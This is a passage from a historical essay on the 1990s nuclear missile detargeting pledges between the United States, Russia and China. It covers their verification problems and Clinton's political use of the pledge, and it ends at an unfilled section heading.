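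The main difficulty is that he did not explain exactly what the tag would read. If it reported the contents of the missile's memory, it would give away the war plan. It would have to report only whether the active setting was a wartime target. Fetter describes a Brookhaven National Laboratory device that does something similar for warheads. It compares the radiation from an object with that of a known warhead type and reveals only whether the two match. But that device measures a physical property of the warhead, while the tag would rely on what the missile's computer reported, so the foreign government would have to trust the computer to report the true setting. If Blair was right that the wartime targets stayed in memory, the government would also have to trust that the missile would not switch to one of them by itself.

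A tag that reported every hour would also miss a change that took ten seconds, and one that reported continuously might raise the alarm only as the missiles were leaving their silos, too late for the other government to do much. A transmitter on a truck-mounted missile, which survives by hiding, might help an enemy find it. Submarines, which Kozin conceded were the hard case, carried more than half of the American missile warheads. For silo missiles, the tags could have shown from day to day that each country was keeping its promise, which is more than either could show in 1994, but they could not have given useful warning that a country was about to break it.

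Blair and colleagues proposed that technicians remove a part from the missile and that electronic seals, also read by satellite, show whether anyone had put it back. This would be a better use of the technology because refitting a part takes much longer than changing a setting, so a broken seal would leave the other government some time to respond.

### Slower measures and the objections to them

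In *De-alerting Strategic Forces*, Blair compared several ways of making missiles slower to launch. He dismissed the 1994 kind of detargeting as cosmetic and wanted a deeper version that would take many hours to reverse.

| Measure | Time to reverse | How well the other side could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Detargeting as in 1994 | Seconds to minutes | Not at all |
| Deeper detargeting | Many hours | Poorly |
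| Turning safety switches in Minuteman silos and sending Trident submarines to sea without certain launch electronics | About 24 hours | To a modest degree |
| Storing warheads in silos and submarine tubes next to their missiles | Days to weeks | Well |
| Moving warheads to depots on land | Weeks to months | Well, but the checks would have to account for every warhead |

One of the more ambitious options was to store warheads beside their missiles. Half of 450 Minuteman silos would hold missiles without warheads, and the other half would hold the warheads. Each of 11 submarines would carry 11 unarmed missiles and keep the warheads in 11 other tubes. An enemy could not destroy all the warheads in one attack because they would be spread over so many places, and Blair thought the force would still deter an attack.

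Options that take longer to reverse are easier to check, but cheating on them would be more dangerous. If both countries had locked all their warheads in a few depots, a government that had secretly kept a handful of weapons could destroy the other's entire stockpile, an advantage it could not gain by cheating on detargeting.

Blair and colleagues report that Russian experts doubted whether the country had enough storage for the warheads it would have to remove. They were considering other ways to disable the missiles, such as disabling the silo lids so that only heavy equipment could open them, removing the battery that powers the guidance system in flight, or replacing the nose cones with flat covers that would keep the missiles from flying.

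Karas reviewed objections to de-alerting beyond the race to re-alert that the Defense Science Board feared. Warheads taken off their missiles might be easier to destroy, which could tempt an aggressor. A delay before launch could also weaken deterrence, because an opponent might seize what it wanted and present the result as settled before the nuclear threat became credible. Karas added that de-alerting might lapse when it was most needed. False alarms are most dangerous during a crisis, when leaders half expect an attack, but that is also when governments would be most likely to put their weapons back on alert.

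Blair answered that the existing forces would race to get ready in a crisis anyway, because Russia kept most of its mobile missiles in garages, most of its submarines in port and its bombers unloaded. He thought planners could design a de-alerted force to be less prone to such a race than the forces both countries already had.

Habiger doubted that there was a problem to solve. In a session with reporters in spring 1998, published as *General Eugene E. Habiger*, he said that Russia had almost 3,000 weapons on alert and that arms-reduction treaties would bring the number below 700. He opposed de-alerting by the United States alone, partly because he thought Russia had a poor record of reciprocating. By his count, the United States had taken 19 steps to reduce nuclear tensions since 1990, and Russia had matched six. One example was the 450 Minuteman II missiles that the United States took off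 alert in 1991. Gorbachev promised to reciprocate, Habiger said, "but he never did". Blair and colleagues wrote that Gorbachev did reciprocate, by ordering the deactivation of more than 500 land-based missiles. That order doesn't prove the missiles were deactivated, and seven years later well-informed Americans still disagreed about whether Russia had kept its promise, even though it involved hundreds of large missiles in known locations.

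Karas judged de-alerting proposals by five criteria: whether the other side could verify them, what they cost, whether the forces could still survive an attack, whether both countries could return to alert equally fast, and whether they would interfere with arms-reduction talks. He found no measure that convincingly met all five. He was more hopeful about de-alerting missiles that the two governments had already agreed to scrap. Neither would need those missiles in a crisis, so neither would have a reason to rush them back onto alert.

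## How the pledge was used in American politics, 1994–1997

The Pentagon called detargeting symbolic when it announced it in May 1994, but Clinton usually presented it to voters as a plain fact about where Russia's missiles were pointed. His speeches are the strongest evidence that a politician used the pledge as cover.

The American Foreign Policy Council, a research group in Washington, collected 130 statements that President Clinton made between May 1994 and February 1997. It took them from the White House's website and other databases, and called the list "One Hundred Thirty And Counting: President Clinton Assures Us No Nuclear Missile Threat Exists". Curt Weldon, a Republican congressman from Pennsylvania, had the list printed in the House record for 20 June 1997. The council was building a case against Clinton and had reason to count generously, but almost every entry gives a date and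 an occasion, so a sceptical reader could look up the speech.

The title goes further than the quotations, most of which are about where missiles were pointed, not whether a threat existed. Weldon told the House that Clinton had said 130 times that no Russian missiles were pointed at America's children, but fewer than half of the quotations mention children. He also counted 22 similar statements by Vice President Al Gore and other officials. The printed list has quotations for 18, plus an entry for Madeleine Albright with only a date and three question marks. Even by a stricter count, Clinton repeated the claim far too often for it to have been a slip.

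### From "each other" to no missiles at all

In the first statement on the list, from Atlanta on 3 May 1994, Clinton accurately said he had signed an agreement under which "we would no longer even point our missiles at each other". But the next day, almost four weeks before the deadline, he told a CNN audience that the missiles were no longer aimed.

By the autumn, Clinton had mostly stopped mentioning that the United States had also agreed not to target Russia. In his Thanksgiving radio address he said parents could put their children to bed "knowing that no Russian missiles are pointed at the children of the United States". The Pentagon had admitted in May that nobody could know this.

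Clinton then sometimes left out Russia as well. In Des Moines in October 1995 he said there was "not a single, solitary nuclear missile pointed at an American child tonight", and added "Not one" twice. In his televised debate with Bob Dole, his Republican opponent, on 6 October 1996, he said there were no nuclear missiles pointed at American children "and have not been in our administration". Neither part of that claim was supportable, because China also had nuclear missiles and had not promised the United States that it would detarget them, and Clinton had been in office for 16 months before the detargeting deadline with Russia.

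Clinton went back and forth between versions of the wording instead of steadily expanding it. He tended to describe the bargain as mutual when speaking to foreign audiences, such as students in Moscow and the UN General Assembly. Of the 130 statements, 33 rule out nuclear missiles of any kind, and 26 of those date from the year before the Dole debate. He referred to Russia again in every listed statement after that debate. An adviser may have noticed the problem, but this is a guess.

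The dates also suggest that the line was useful in campaigns. Clinton used it 21 times in the month before the congressional elections of November 1994 and 20 times in the eight weeks before the presidential election of 1996, which together make up about a third of the list.

Other officials also made errors. In September 1994 Gore credited "the taking of Russian missiles off alert", which had not happened. In October 1996 Anthony Lake, the national security adviser, said that detargeting had eliminated the risk to Americans of an accidental launch. Detargeting had at most changed where an accidentally launched missile would land, and it had not changed even that if Bruce Blair was right about how Russian missiles behaved.

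In a March 1995 speech to the Nixon Center, Clinton said that Russian missiles were no longer pointed at American cities. He then praised the START I treaty's on-site inspections, thanks to which "each of us knows exactly what the other is doing". A listener could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the inspections also covered where the missiles were aimed.

The narrower claim, that no Russian missiles were aimed at the United States, may well have been true, and even Blair's account of the Russian settings supported it. Weldon went too far when he told the House that the claim was "not true". His evidence showed only that Clinton couldn't know whether it was true and that, even if it was, it would matter little in a crisis.

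### Missile defence and the March 1997 hearing

Weldon's main complaint was that Clinton's assurances weakened support for military spending, and in particular for a national missile defence, both of which Weldon wanted. He told the House that Congress decides how much to spend on the armed forces largely by how threatened the public feels, and that Clinton had used the presidency's "bully pulpit" to persuade people that they were safe.

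Clinton himself had connected the pledge with missile defence. In Duluth, four days before the 1994 elections, he mocked the Republicans for promising to "bring back Star Wars", the nickname for Ronald Reagan's missile defence programme, and asked how much their promises would cost. In the same speech he said that no Russian missiles were pointed at the children of Minnesota. The council left out some words between the two passages, so he may not have meant one as an argument for the other. But he had also paired them in Des Moines the day before, where he put the cost of the Republican programme at a trillion dollars.

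Weldon's subcommittee on military research and development took testimony on the pledge in 1997. Blair testified about what had happened to the missiles. J. Michael Waller, who had worked with Russian politicians on outside checks on their government, testified about the politics on 13 March. In *Russian Nuclear Missile De-Targeting and the Presidential Narrative*, Waller (1997) counted 147 statements by Clinton, Gore and senior officials up to the end of 1996, including at least 33 in which the president or vice president said that no nuclear missiles at all were aimed at the United States.

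Waller described the agreement's stated purpose as protection against an accidental or unauthorized launch. He argued that the administration had turned this into a claim that the nuclear threat was over. People who believed this would see no reason to pay for missile defence or newer nuclear weapons, to restrict sales of advanced computers to Russia and China, or to attach military conditions to loans for Moscow. The administration could then continue policies that Waller thought dangerous.

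He compared the speeches with a chronology of Russian actions to show how poorly they matched events. On 25 January 1995, the Norwegian rocket set off a false alarm in Moscow. The next day, Clinton told NBC that no Russian missiles were pointed at America and didn't mention the alarm. Clinton repeated the claim at a conference in October 1995, while Russia's rocket forces were holding a large nuclear exercise. He repeated it again in a written statement on 28 June 1996, the same day that three Russian submarines launched missiles together in a test. Six weeks before that test, a Russian magazine had quoted the navy's chief of operations as saying that submarine missiles could be given their targets again within an hour, without the boats returning to port.

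Most of this does not contradict what Clinton said. A country can test and build new missiles while keeping its deployed ones detargeted. The chronology is better evidence against the impression, which Clinton encouraged, that the threat had gone. In Chicago in June 1995, he said the Cold War was over, added "That means we don't have to worry about nuclear annihilation", and immediately turned to the missiles no longer pointed at Americans.

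Waller also accused the administration of keeping the public ignorant. He quoted William Cohen, who as a Republican senator had complained in 1995 that a report on Russia's new military doctrine, which Congress had demanded at his proposal, was "classified from cover to cover". By the time of the hearing Cohen was Clinton's defense secretary, and Waller invited him to publish the details.

### Whether voters believed it

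The claim that the speeches changed public opinion is the weakest part of the case. Waller did not cite a poll, and neither did Weldon in the June debate. Both reasoned that people who hear a president say something often enough will believe it. That is plausible, but they needed to show that voters accepted the president's claim and that those who did became less willing to pay for missile defence. A poll on defence spending alone would not settle the question, since Americans in the 1990s might have wanted to spend less because the Soviet Union no longer existed.

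Waller's own testimony contains another explanation for the lack of a missile defence. He wrote that the administration was blocking one because it was committed to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, a 1972 agreement with Moscow that restricted such systems. By his account, Democratic senators acted at the administration's request in June 1996 when they held up a bill to deploy a missile defence. Those senators did not depend on campaign speeches for information about Russian missiles. The public's lack of alarm may have made the bill easier to resist, but Waller gave no evidence that it was decisive.

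The Democrats lost both houses of Congress in 1994, even though Clinton had used the line so often in the last month of the campaign. The record is therefore much better evidence of what he wanted voters to believe than of what they believed.

### Yeltsin's surprise in Paris

Two months after the hearing, a remark by Yeltsin put the difference between detargeting a missile and disarming it on the front pages. On 27 May 1997 he joined the leaders of NATO's 16 members in Paris to sign the Founding Act, which gave Russia a voice in the alliance's affairs but no veto. After the signing, he returned to the lectern and spoke without a script. The Associated Press quoted him as saying, "All nuclear warheads aimed at NATO countries will be taken off combat duty today." Clinton's interpreter translated this as a promise to remove the warheads, and American officials hurried out of the room to find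 out what he meant.

Yeltsin's own delegation was just as surprised, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Yeltsin Vow to Remove Warheads Stuns NATO*. Removing the warheads would have been a far bigger step than detargeting, because it would have been slow to reverse and other countries could have checked it.

Yeltsin's aides chose the smaller promise, and his spokesman, Sergei Yastrzhembsky, said the president meant that warheads would not be targeted at the countries that had signed the act. The Russian defence ministry said the missiles would no longer be on "combat duty against NATO countries", according to RFE/RL's *Newsline* (1997), a digest from the American-funded broadcaster. The next day, the Jamestown Foundation's *Yeltsin's Missile Pledge* reported more detail from officials in Moscow, who said the missiles would come off combat alert and that "zero flight missions" would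 replace their targeting programs. Blair had also described a zero flight plan for Russian missiles, but he believed the wartime targets stayed in the missiles' memory, whereas these officials said the programs would be erased.

The larger promise partly survived. Yevgeny Primakov, the Russian foreign minister, told reporters that there would be talks on removing the warheads altogether. That afternoon a reporter asked Clinton's press secretary, Mike McCurry, whether the United States would support this. He replied that arms control depended on the Russian parliament ratifying START II (White House, *Press Briefing by Mike McCurry*, 1997). In 1994, Clinton and Yeltsin had tied the removal of warheads to the same treaty.

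McCurry said that some Russian speakers on his side thought Yeltsin had used neither the usual word for detargeting nor the one for removing warheads. *Meeting with Russian President Yeltsin* (1997), a declassified White House record, shows that when the two presidents met at five o'clock, Clinton thanked Yeltsin for his remarks on "detargeting weapons aimed at Europe" and suggested that experts discuss them "so that we do not mischaracterize it to the press". The next passage is still classified. Samuel Berger, who had succeeded Lake as national security adviser, told reporters afterwards that at least the first steps would extend the existing detargeting agreement to the rest of NATO (briefing published by The American Presidency Project). Clinton was more careful that afternoon about what a detargeting pledge meant than he had been in his campaign speeches.

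Yeltsin's offer also raised doubt about the 1994 promise. A White House official had understood the Moscow Declaration to mean that the missiles would be aimed at nobody. If Russia had done that, it would have had no strategic missiles left to aim away from NATO countries in 1997. Yet American officials told the Associated Press that large numbers of Russian missiles were pointed at France, although they did not know how many were aimed at NATO territory as a whole. McCurry was sure only that the United States and Russia did not target each other and that Russia had some kind of understanding with Britain and France. The administration apparently could not tell whether Russia had read the 1994 promise narrowly from the start or Yeltsin was making the same promise again.

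### The administration's defence

A reporter asked McCurry what Yeltsin's announcement was worth if it meant only detargeting. He conceded that crews could retarget warheads "fairly quickly and fairly easily". But he said that keeping ready missiles untargeted was still a confidence-building measure and made both countries safer "in moments of crisis". When another reporter asked whether "quickly" meant minutes, he would not give a number but said the White House had never disputed the published accounts.

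Supporters' two best arguments were that detargeting showed how much relations had improved and that it protected against accidents. Officials had used both in 1994, and the Arms Control Association's *Yeltsin Offers (Confusing) 'Detargeting' Pledge* summarised them at the time. The argument about crises was weaker because crews would be most likely to put the targets back during a crisis.

The argument about better relations is reasonable as far as it concerns the two governments. A gesture can build some confidence between people who understand its limits, and both governments knew how easily this one could be reversed. Voters in Des Moines could not be expected to know that, and the quotations on the council's list never mention that Russia could restore the targets in minutes or that nobody could verify the change. McCurry mentioned the first of these facts in a single sentence and still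 defended the policy.

### Weldon's amendment

Three weeks after the Paris summit, Weldon proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill. It required the president to certify three things to Congress by 1 January 1998:

1. whether the United States could verify by technical means that a Russian ICBM was or was not targeted at a site in the United States;
2. how long it would take to retarget a detargeted Russian ICBM at such a site;
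3. whether a detargeted missile would automatically return to an American target if it launched by accident.

Weldon described the amendment as a demand that Clinton "put up or shut up" about his claim, but its text was milder. Clinton could have satisfied the first requirement by certifying that the United States had no way to verify the targets.

According to the conference report on the bill, which the House of Representatives published that October, the defense secretary had already told Congress on 16 May that the United States could not independently verify the Russian detargeting and that Russia could reverse it within minutes. His statement answered two of Weldon's three questions before Weldon asked them. The third question came from Blair's testimony about accidental launches.

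Weldon said he had no other recourse because Clinton had kept making the claim even after the Pentagon reported that nobody could verify it. The last entry on the list Weldon submitted is from 4 February 1997, more than three months before the Pentagon's report, so the list does not show Clinton repeating the claim after the report. McCurry did repeat it in Paris 11 days after the report, though he added the warning about retargeting.

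Ronald Dellums, a California Democrat, opposed the amendment but said he agreed with its substance. He wanted a report instead of a certification. He argued that a president could certify that something was so, but that it made no sense to certify "whether" it was. He also asked how anyone could certify the time it would take to retarget a Russian missile, and objected to a requirement that nobody could meet. His first point was mostly about drafting. The second was stronger, because Blair and General Habiger soon disagreed over whether retargeting would take ten seconds or ten minutes. A report could have explained the disagreement and given both estimates, while a certification would have pushed Clinton to endorse one. Dellums also wanted the bill to encourage further work on making such promises verifiable.

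Weldon agreed to work with him on the wording. After a voice vote, the chairman judged that the noes had won, so Weldon demanded a recorded vote, which the chairman postponed. The House must have later approved the amendment, because the bill it sent to negotiators from both chambers contained the same three requirements. The Senate's bill had nothing similar. In October the negotiators dropped the certification and instead asked the president for a report on the detargeting of Russian missiles, much as Dellums had proposed. They praised efforts to lower the threat of nuclear war but wanted "a careful analysis of the advantages and limitations" of the agreement.

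After asking for a study of the detargeting pledge, which nobody could verify, Congress used the next provision of the same bill to restrict a measure that other countries could check, the early deactivation of American strategic weapons. The Senate had wanted to prohibit substantial early deactivation, for example by removing warheads, unless the defense secretary met certain conditions. The negotiators settled on a one-year ban on spending money to carry out any agreement for such deactivations until the president had made certain determinations.

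## China's pledges with Russia in 1994 and the United States in 1998

On 3 September 1994, less than eight months after the Moscow Declaration, Yeltsin and the Chinese president, Jiang Zemin, signed a joint statement in the Kremlin that included a detargeting pledge. They also promised not to be the first to use nuclear weapons against each other, which Clinton and Yeltsin had not done. China later asked the United States for both promises together, but the Clinton administration wanted only detargeting, and the disagreement delayed a Chinese-American pledge until June 1998. China had not yet made that pledge when Clinton told an Iowa crowd in October 1995 that no nuclear missile was pointed at an American child.

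### Two promises between neighbours

Jiang and Yeltsin restated the terms in a declaration they signed in Beijing on 25 April 1996, which their UN ambassadors circulated with the *Letter dated 2 May 1996 from the Permanent Representatives* (Qin and Lavrov, 1996). The no-first-use promise covered all nuclear weapons, but the detargeting promise covered only "strategic" ones, a word the presidents did not define. This gap matters more between China and Russia than between either of them and the United States, because neighbours can hit many of each other's cities and bases with shorter-range missiles that might not count as strategic.

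The nuclear statement was part of a larger settlement. *2 Giants Are Foes No More* (1994), a New York Times dispatch reprinted in the Roanoke Times, recalled that Chinese and Soviet troops had fought along the border in the 1960s and that many people thought any new world war would begin there. At the 1994 summit the presidents settled the last 34 miles of their western border, in the Altai Mountains, which left only three small river islands in dispute along a 2,725-mile land border, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China, Russia Settle Final Land Border Dispute* (1994). The presidents also promised not to use force against each other and agreed to more talks on reducing troops along the border.

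Russia had practical reasons to want peace with China. On the day of the ceremony, its last soldiers in Germany and the Baltic states came home. Its army was shrinking, and a quiet Chinese border would let commanders send much of it south, where ethnic wars in the Caucasus and Central Asia threatened to spread into Russia. Another reason was trade with China, which had almost doubled in three years, to $7.7 billion in 1993, making China Russia's second-largest trading partner after Germany. The New York Times dispatch rated the summit's economic agreements above its arms control.

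The dispatch called the detargeting promise "largely symbolic" because, according to Western military officials, China did not target its ballistic missiles in advance. Russia may have had little to change either, if it had already stopped aiming its missiles at any country under the Moscow Declaration. If Bruce Blair was right that those missiles kept wartime targets in memory, one launched by mistake might still have headed for Beijing.

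According to The Independent's *Sino-Russian deal*, China and Russia stressed that they were not forming a union and would not join forces against a third country. The presidents also did not discuss nuclear testing, which China refused to stop even as it promised not to aim its weapons at Russia.

### China's campaign for no first use

On 16 October 1964, the day of its first nuclear test, China had promised never to use nuclear weapons first. The Chinese Foreign Ministry records that in the same statement China proposed a conference of heads of state to discuss banning the weapons altogether. The promise had no conditions, and it was still Chinese policy according to a government white paper that China Daily published in November 2025.

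In January 1994, the month of the Moscow Declaration, China sent a draft treaty on mutual no first use to the United States, Russia, Britain and France. A white paper published by China Daily (2005) describes this as part of an effort to persuade the nuclear powers to adopt mutual pledges of no first use and detargeting. The paper then cites China's statement with Russia, in which the two countries made both pledges to each other.

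A government that will fire only after a nuclear attack gives up little by leaving its missiles without targets in peacetime, because it can set the targets after the attack. A government that may fire first has more reason to keep its missiles targeted. From this point of view, an American promise to stop aiming missiles at China from day to day would be incomplete without a promise of no first use, because the United States could still restore the targets and fire first.

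Both promises are hard to verify. A no-first-use pledge concerns what a government would decide in a war, so an inspector has even less to examine than with a target setting. But a government can build forces that suit the pledge, for example by keeping them slow to launch and able to survive an attack, and other countries can observe some of this over the years.

### An exception to Russia's 1993 doctrine

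Russia's promise to China conflicted with its general policy. In November 1993, ten months before the Kremlin summit, Yeltsin had approved a military doctrine that dropped the Soviet Union's 1982 pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. Russia's conventional forces had become much weaker, which gave it a reason to keep the option of using nuclear weapons first if it was losing a conventional war.

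Russia might have needed that threat most against countries such as China, which the Los Angeles Times called Russia's most powerful neighbour. Russia would therefore have given up something valuable if it meant to keep its promise to China. China gave up nothing new by making the same promise, because it had already made that promise to the whole world.

The promise of no first use is weak evidence that Russia meant it, because Yeltsin or a successor could have broken it within minutes if a war had gone badly. Russia's plans for its army are better evidence. Russia would hardly have planned to move soldiers away from the Chinese border if it expected to fight China, and if it did not expect to fight, it risked little by promising no first use. Both promises are easier to explain as results of improved relations than as causes of them.

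### From a joint statement to a treaty

In their 1996 declaration, Jiang and Yeltsin repeated the nuclear promises in one sentence, alongside more substantial measures. They agreed to set up a telephone hotline, finish surveying and marking the border, and carry out a new agreement with Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan on military confidence-building in the border areas. The 1994 summit had produced only an intention to cut troops, and in 1996 the two governments were still trying to conclude a deal on reductions. The five countries reached that deal in April 1997.

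Each country could check that the border markers were in place and could see much of what the other did with its troops along the frontier. Neither could see whether the other was keeping its detargeting promise. If the two governments trusted each other more by the end of the decade, the border agreements probably contributed more to that than the detargeting promise did.

On 16 July 2001 Jiang and Vladimir Putin, Yeltsin's successor, put the nuclear promises into a treaty of friendship. Sidorov and Hu (2001), the two countries' ambassadors to the Conference on Disarmament, sent the conference the text with their *Letter dated 14 August 2001 from the Permanent Representative*. In Article 2 the two countries "reaffirm their commitments" not to use nuclear weapons first against each other and not to aim "strategic nuclear missiles" at each other. In 1996 they had written "weapons" instead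 of "missiles", so the treaty's wording, at least in the UN's English translation, leaves out nuclear bombs.

The treaty was to last 20 years and then renew itself every five years unless one country gave notice a year before it expired. The Moscow Declaration had no such terms and, in Russia's view, no legal force. The treaty's legal effect is still debatable, because the two countries reaffirmed earlier commitments instead of making new ones. They also added no way to check where the missiles were aimed. Breaking the promise would now mean breaking a treaty, which could damage a government's reputation more than ignoring a joint statement would, but only if the other government found out.

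### Why Washington refused

The United States sought its own detargeting agreement with China before Jiang visited Washington in October 1997. American officials told the New York Times that the attempt failed because China also insisted on a mutual promise not to use nuclear weapons first (Erlanger, 1998, *U.S. Seeks Pact With China on Targeting Missiles*).

The United States had always refused to promise not to use nuclear weapons first. During the Cold War, NATO thought it might need them to stop a large conventional Soviet-led invasion of Western Europe. By 1998 that danger had gone, but Japan and countries in Southeast Asia still relied on American nuclear protection. "There are alliance reasons in Asia not to change it, as well," a senior official told Erlanger. If the United States made this promise to China, its allies might doubt that it would use nuclear weapons to stop a conventional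 Chinese attack.

Erlanger cited another American objection, that promises of no first use are "essentially meaningless and unverifiable". This is a strange reason to refuse such a promise while asking for detargeting, which critics described the same way. If a no-first-use promise had really been meaningless, the United States could have made one to China without giving anything up and obtained the detargeting agreement in 1997.

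The alliance objection is more convincing because it assumes that the promise would mean something to Japan. Even a promise that nobody can verify can do harm if a third country changes its plans after hearing it. Aiming American missiles at the ocean in peacetime was unlikely to make any ally feel less protected, since the United States could aim them again whenever an ally was in danger. Detargeting was acceptable to Washington because it left its commitments to allies unchanged.

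Russia faced no comparable difficulty with China because it had no ally in East Asia that relied on it to threaten a nuclear response to a Chinese conventional attack, as Japan relied on the United States.

### The search for something to announce

Clinton was due in China on 25 June 1998, the first American president to visit since the army crushed the Tiananmen Square protests in 1989. Both governments needed results to announce. The South China Morning Post's *Pact 'to enhance security for both'* reported that the White House had considered lifting some of its 1989 sanctions in return for tighter Chinese controls on missile sales, but had dropped the idea under political pressure. The article said a detargeting deal would have "little practical use" but could provide "a public relations rescue".

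China had already made its easier concessions, including a written promise at the October 1997 summit to end its cooperation with Iran's civil nuclear programme. In March 1998 the United States asked it to join the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of countries that restrict missile exports, and to stop all missile cooperation with Iran. The United States offered to let China launch more American satellites in return, but China refused, as Diamond reported for the Arms Control Association in *Sino-U.S. Summit Yields Modest Advances in Arms Control Agenda*.

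Two events that spring made detargeting more attractive. In May, India and then Pakistan tested nuclear weapons. The Washington Times also reported a CIA estimate that about 13 Chinese strategic missiles were targeted on the United States. Republicans in Congress expressed shock, which surprised administration officials. These officials and China specialists told Erlanger it was common knowledge that China aimed weapons at the United States, and that the United States aimed many times more at China.

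These officials apparently contradicted the Pentagon's 1994 announcement that it had detargeted all its strategic missiles. Both statements could be true if the officials meant the war plan, which can include Chinese targets even when the missiles have none set. The 13 missiles the CIA cited could be "targeted" in the same sense, which would also fit Western officials' statements in 1994 that Chinese missiles had no targets set in advance. Newspaper readers could not tell which meaning applied.

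Sandra Kristoff, the National Security Council's Asia director, went to Beijing in mid-June to negotiate. On 16 June a reporter asked McCurry whether American missiles were then targeted at China. He declined to discuss it, according to a White House transcript, and added that "we live in a world of deterrence". He agreed that an ICBM's settings could be changed quickly but said that a detargeting agreement was also "a commentary on what your doctrine is with respect to use".

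That was close to the Chinese position, since it linked missile targeting to when a country would use its missiles. When a reporter asked McCurry to explain, he said that a country without targeted missiles was not on a "hair trigger" in anticipation of a first strike. The reporter pointed out that China wasn't on a hair trigger anyway, because it had promised not to use nuclear weapons first. McCurry replied that some people might try to make that argument.

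### Berger's case

Samuel Berger, the national security adviser, defended the proposed agreement in Xian on 26 June, the day before the announcement. According to the White House's *Press Briefing by Mike McCurry and National Security Advisor Sandy Berger* (1998), he expected China's commitment not to target American cities to "preclude the danger of an accidental launch", a benefit he called "not insubstantial". He also expected the agreement to build confidence, because countries working on a better relationship don't aim missiles at each other as adversaries do.

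In arguing for the agreement, Berger illustrated the danger by recalling that "entire movies were based on swans going across radar screens". In such stories, a radar crew mistakes birds for missiles and a government launches its own missiles in response. Detargeting would do almost nothing to prevent this, because the government launches deliberately, on a false warning.

The administration had also rated the danger of an accidental launch lower when that suited its case. In April 1996 William Perry, then defense secretary, argued that the United States did not need a national missile defense. According to *No nukes pointed this way?*, a Washington Times article (Waller, 1998), Perry acknowledged that a Russian or Chinese missile might be launched by accident or without authority but called the probability "remote". In Xian, Berger did not explain why the danger had become substantial by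 1998.

His other argument was more modest and easier to defend. The two governments could reasonably use an agreement to say publicly that their relationship was improving, as long as nobody mistook it for a limit on their forces. Berger did not know whether China would accept, but he said the United States would not change its policy on no first use, which he called "a bottom red line for us".

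### The announcement in Beijing

China accepted. At a news conference in the Great Hall of the People on 27 June, Jiang said that he and Clinton had decided not to target "the strategic nuclear weapons under their respective control at each other", and that this showed the world that the two countries were "partners, not adversaries". He then restated no first use as China's own policy, not a joint one. The transcript follows the Clinton administration's *Remarks Prior to Discussions With President Jiang Zemin of China in Beijing* (1998). Clinton described the agreement as a promise "not to target our nuclear missiles at each other", whereas Jiang had referred to "strategic nuclear weapons".

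A reporter asked whether the two sides had discussed no first use in the negotiations and whether the United States had made any concessions. Clinton said the short answer was no. He was probably referring to concessions, because no first use had come up in the earlier talks. He added that the American position was "a product of decades of experience in a former time" and that the United States was not prepared to change it.

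Clinton then gave three reasons for the agreement. He said it would "completely eliminate the prospect ever of any kind of accidental launch", show mutual confidence and trust, and send a helpful signal in the other direction after the Indian and Pakistani nuclear tests.

Jiang asked to add a brief explanation. He repeated the joint detargeting promise and said "Full stop". He repeated that the countries were partners and said "Full stop again", which drew a laugh. Then he repeated China's promise of no first use and ended it the same way. Separating the statements let him accept detargeting on its own without giving up China's view that no first use also mattered.

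Neither president explained in his answer why China had dropped the condition it had insisted on eight months earlier. The deadline set by the visit probably helped. American officials had told Erlanger that the Chinese tended to make their hardest decisions at the last moment, and Berger thought they were trying to make the visit a success.

China also gave up very little. It kept its own promise of no first use and could keep asking the United States to make one. In return, Jiang heard an American president endorse a partnership with China while Republicans in Congress were accusing it of threatening American cities. On paper, China had the better bargain, since thousands of American warheads could reach China and only a few Chinese missiles could reach the United States. The United States obtained a Chinese promise it had sought for at least eight months without having to alarm its allies,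 and Clinton could return with an arms control agreement.

The detargeting agreement was a weak response to the nuclear tests in South Asia. A change in where China and the United States aimed their weapons, or a promise of one, gave India and Pakistan no reason to give up theirs. China's exports mattered more. By Erlanger's account, China had given Pakistan expertise, a bomb design and fissile material in the 1980s. On 4 June, China and the other four permanent members of the Security Council had agreed to prevent exports that could help Indian or Pakistani nuclear weapons or ballistic missiles. American officials found this pledge vague and wanted China to write it into law. In Beijing, the two governments repeated the pledge in a joint statement in almost the same words.

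### Whether the agreement could prevent an accident

Detargeting at best changes where a missile lands, so whatever missiles China had, Clinton was wrong to claim that the agreement would prevent accidental launches. CBS News' *Highlights Of U.S.-China Summit* repeated the claim without correcting it.

Where a misfired missile would land depended on what it did without a wartime target. Neither president said what a Chinese missile would do in that case, and Jiang did not say whether China would load an ocean target, erase its targets or leave its missiles as they were.

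China kept most details of its nuclear forces secret. Western analysts generally believed that in the 1990s it stored warheads apart from its missiles, and that the missiles able to reach the United States used liquid fuel and were kept unfueled until crews prepared them for launch. If this is correct, an accidental launch was very unlikely on an ordinary day, because a crew would first have had to fuel the missile and attach a warhead, which would probably have taken hours.

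These precautions would have protected Americans far better than the agreement did. They resembled the separate storage of warheads that Yeltsin had proposed in 1992. During a crisis, China might have fuelled the missiles and attached the warheads, making an accident possible. But the crews would presumably have loaded targets then too, so the detargeting promise would have lapsed just when it could have helped.

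The agreement also did not commit China to keep storing its warheads separately. China could have begun keeping its missiles fuelled and armed at all times without breaking its promise, as long as it did not aim them at the United States. The Clinton administration had obtained no promise about the measures that probably made an accident so unlikely.

### Nothing for Washington to change

On 7 July, ten days after the announcement, a reporter asked Kenneth Bacon, the Pentagon spokesman, whether the two countries had worked out any details of the agreement or discussed visits to each other's nuclear arsenals. Bacon said he was "not up on the details", according to the Defense Department's transcript. He said that Clinton had been home for only three days, that it would not be surprising if some details were unsettled, and that they would be worked out "as necessary".

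The pledge with Russia followed months of talks between the two defence ministries about procedures, and it came with a deadline. In 1998 the presidents announced the agreement before the procedures were settled, and ten days later the Pentagon's spokesman could not say how it would work. Nobody could inspect the missiles, so a description of China's procedure was the most useful information the United States could have hoped for.

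The reporter then asked whether the United States would have to do anything to carry out the agreement. Bacon replied that American forces had been detargeted since 1994 and "have not been aimed at any country", which implies that the United States had nothing to do. If Western officials were also right that China did not target its missiles in advance, the agreement may not have changed the targeting of any missile in either country.

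Bacon knew much more about another result of the summit, an agreement that China and the United States would send observers to some of each other's military exercises. China had already accepted an invitation for two observers to spend five days aboard ships in a naval exercise around Hawaii that month, and the new agreement would let Americans watch Chinese exercises in return. Bacon called this "a rather important confidence-building measure" that could reduce the chance of miscalculation. The agreement was small and its details were unsettled too, but an officer aboard a ship can see how another navy operates, whereas detargeting would produce no change that anyone in either country could see.

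### The contradiction with Clinton's earlier claims

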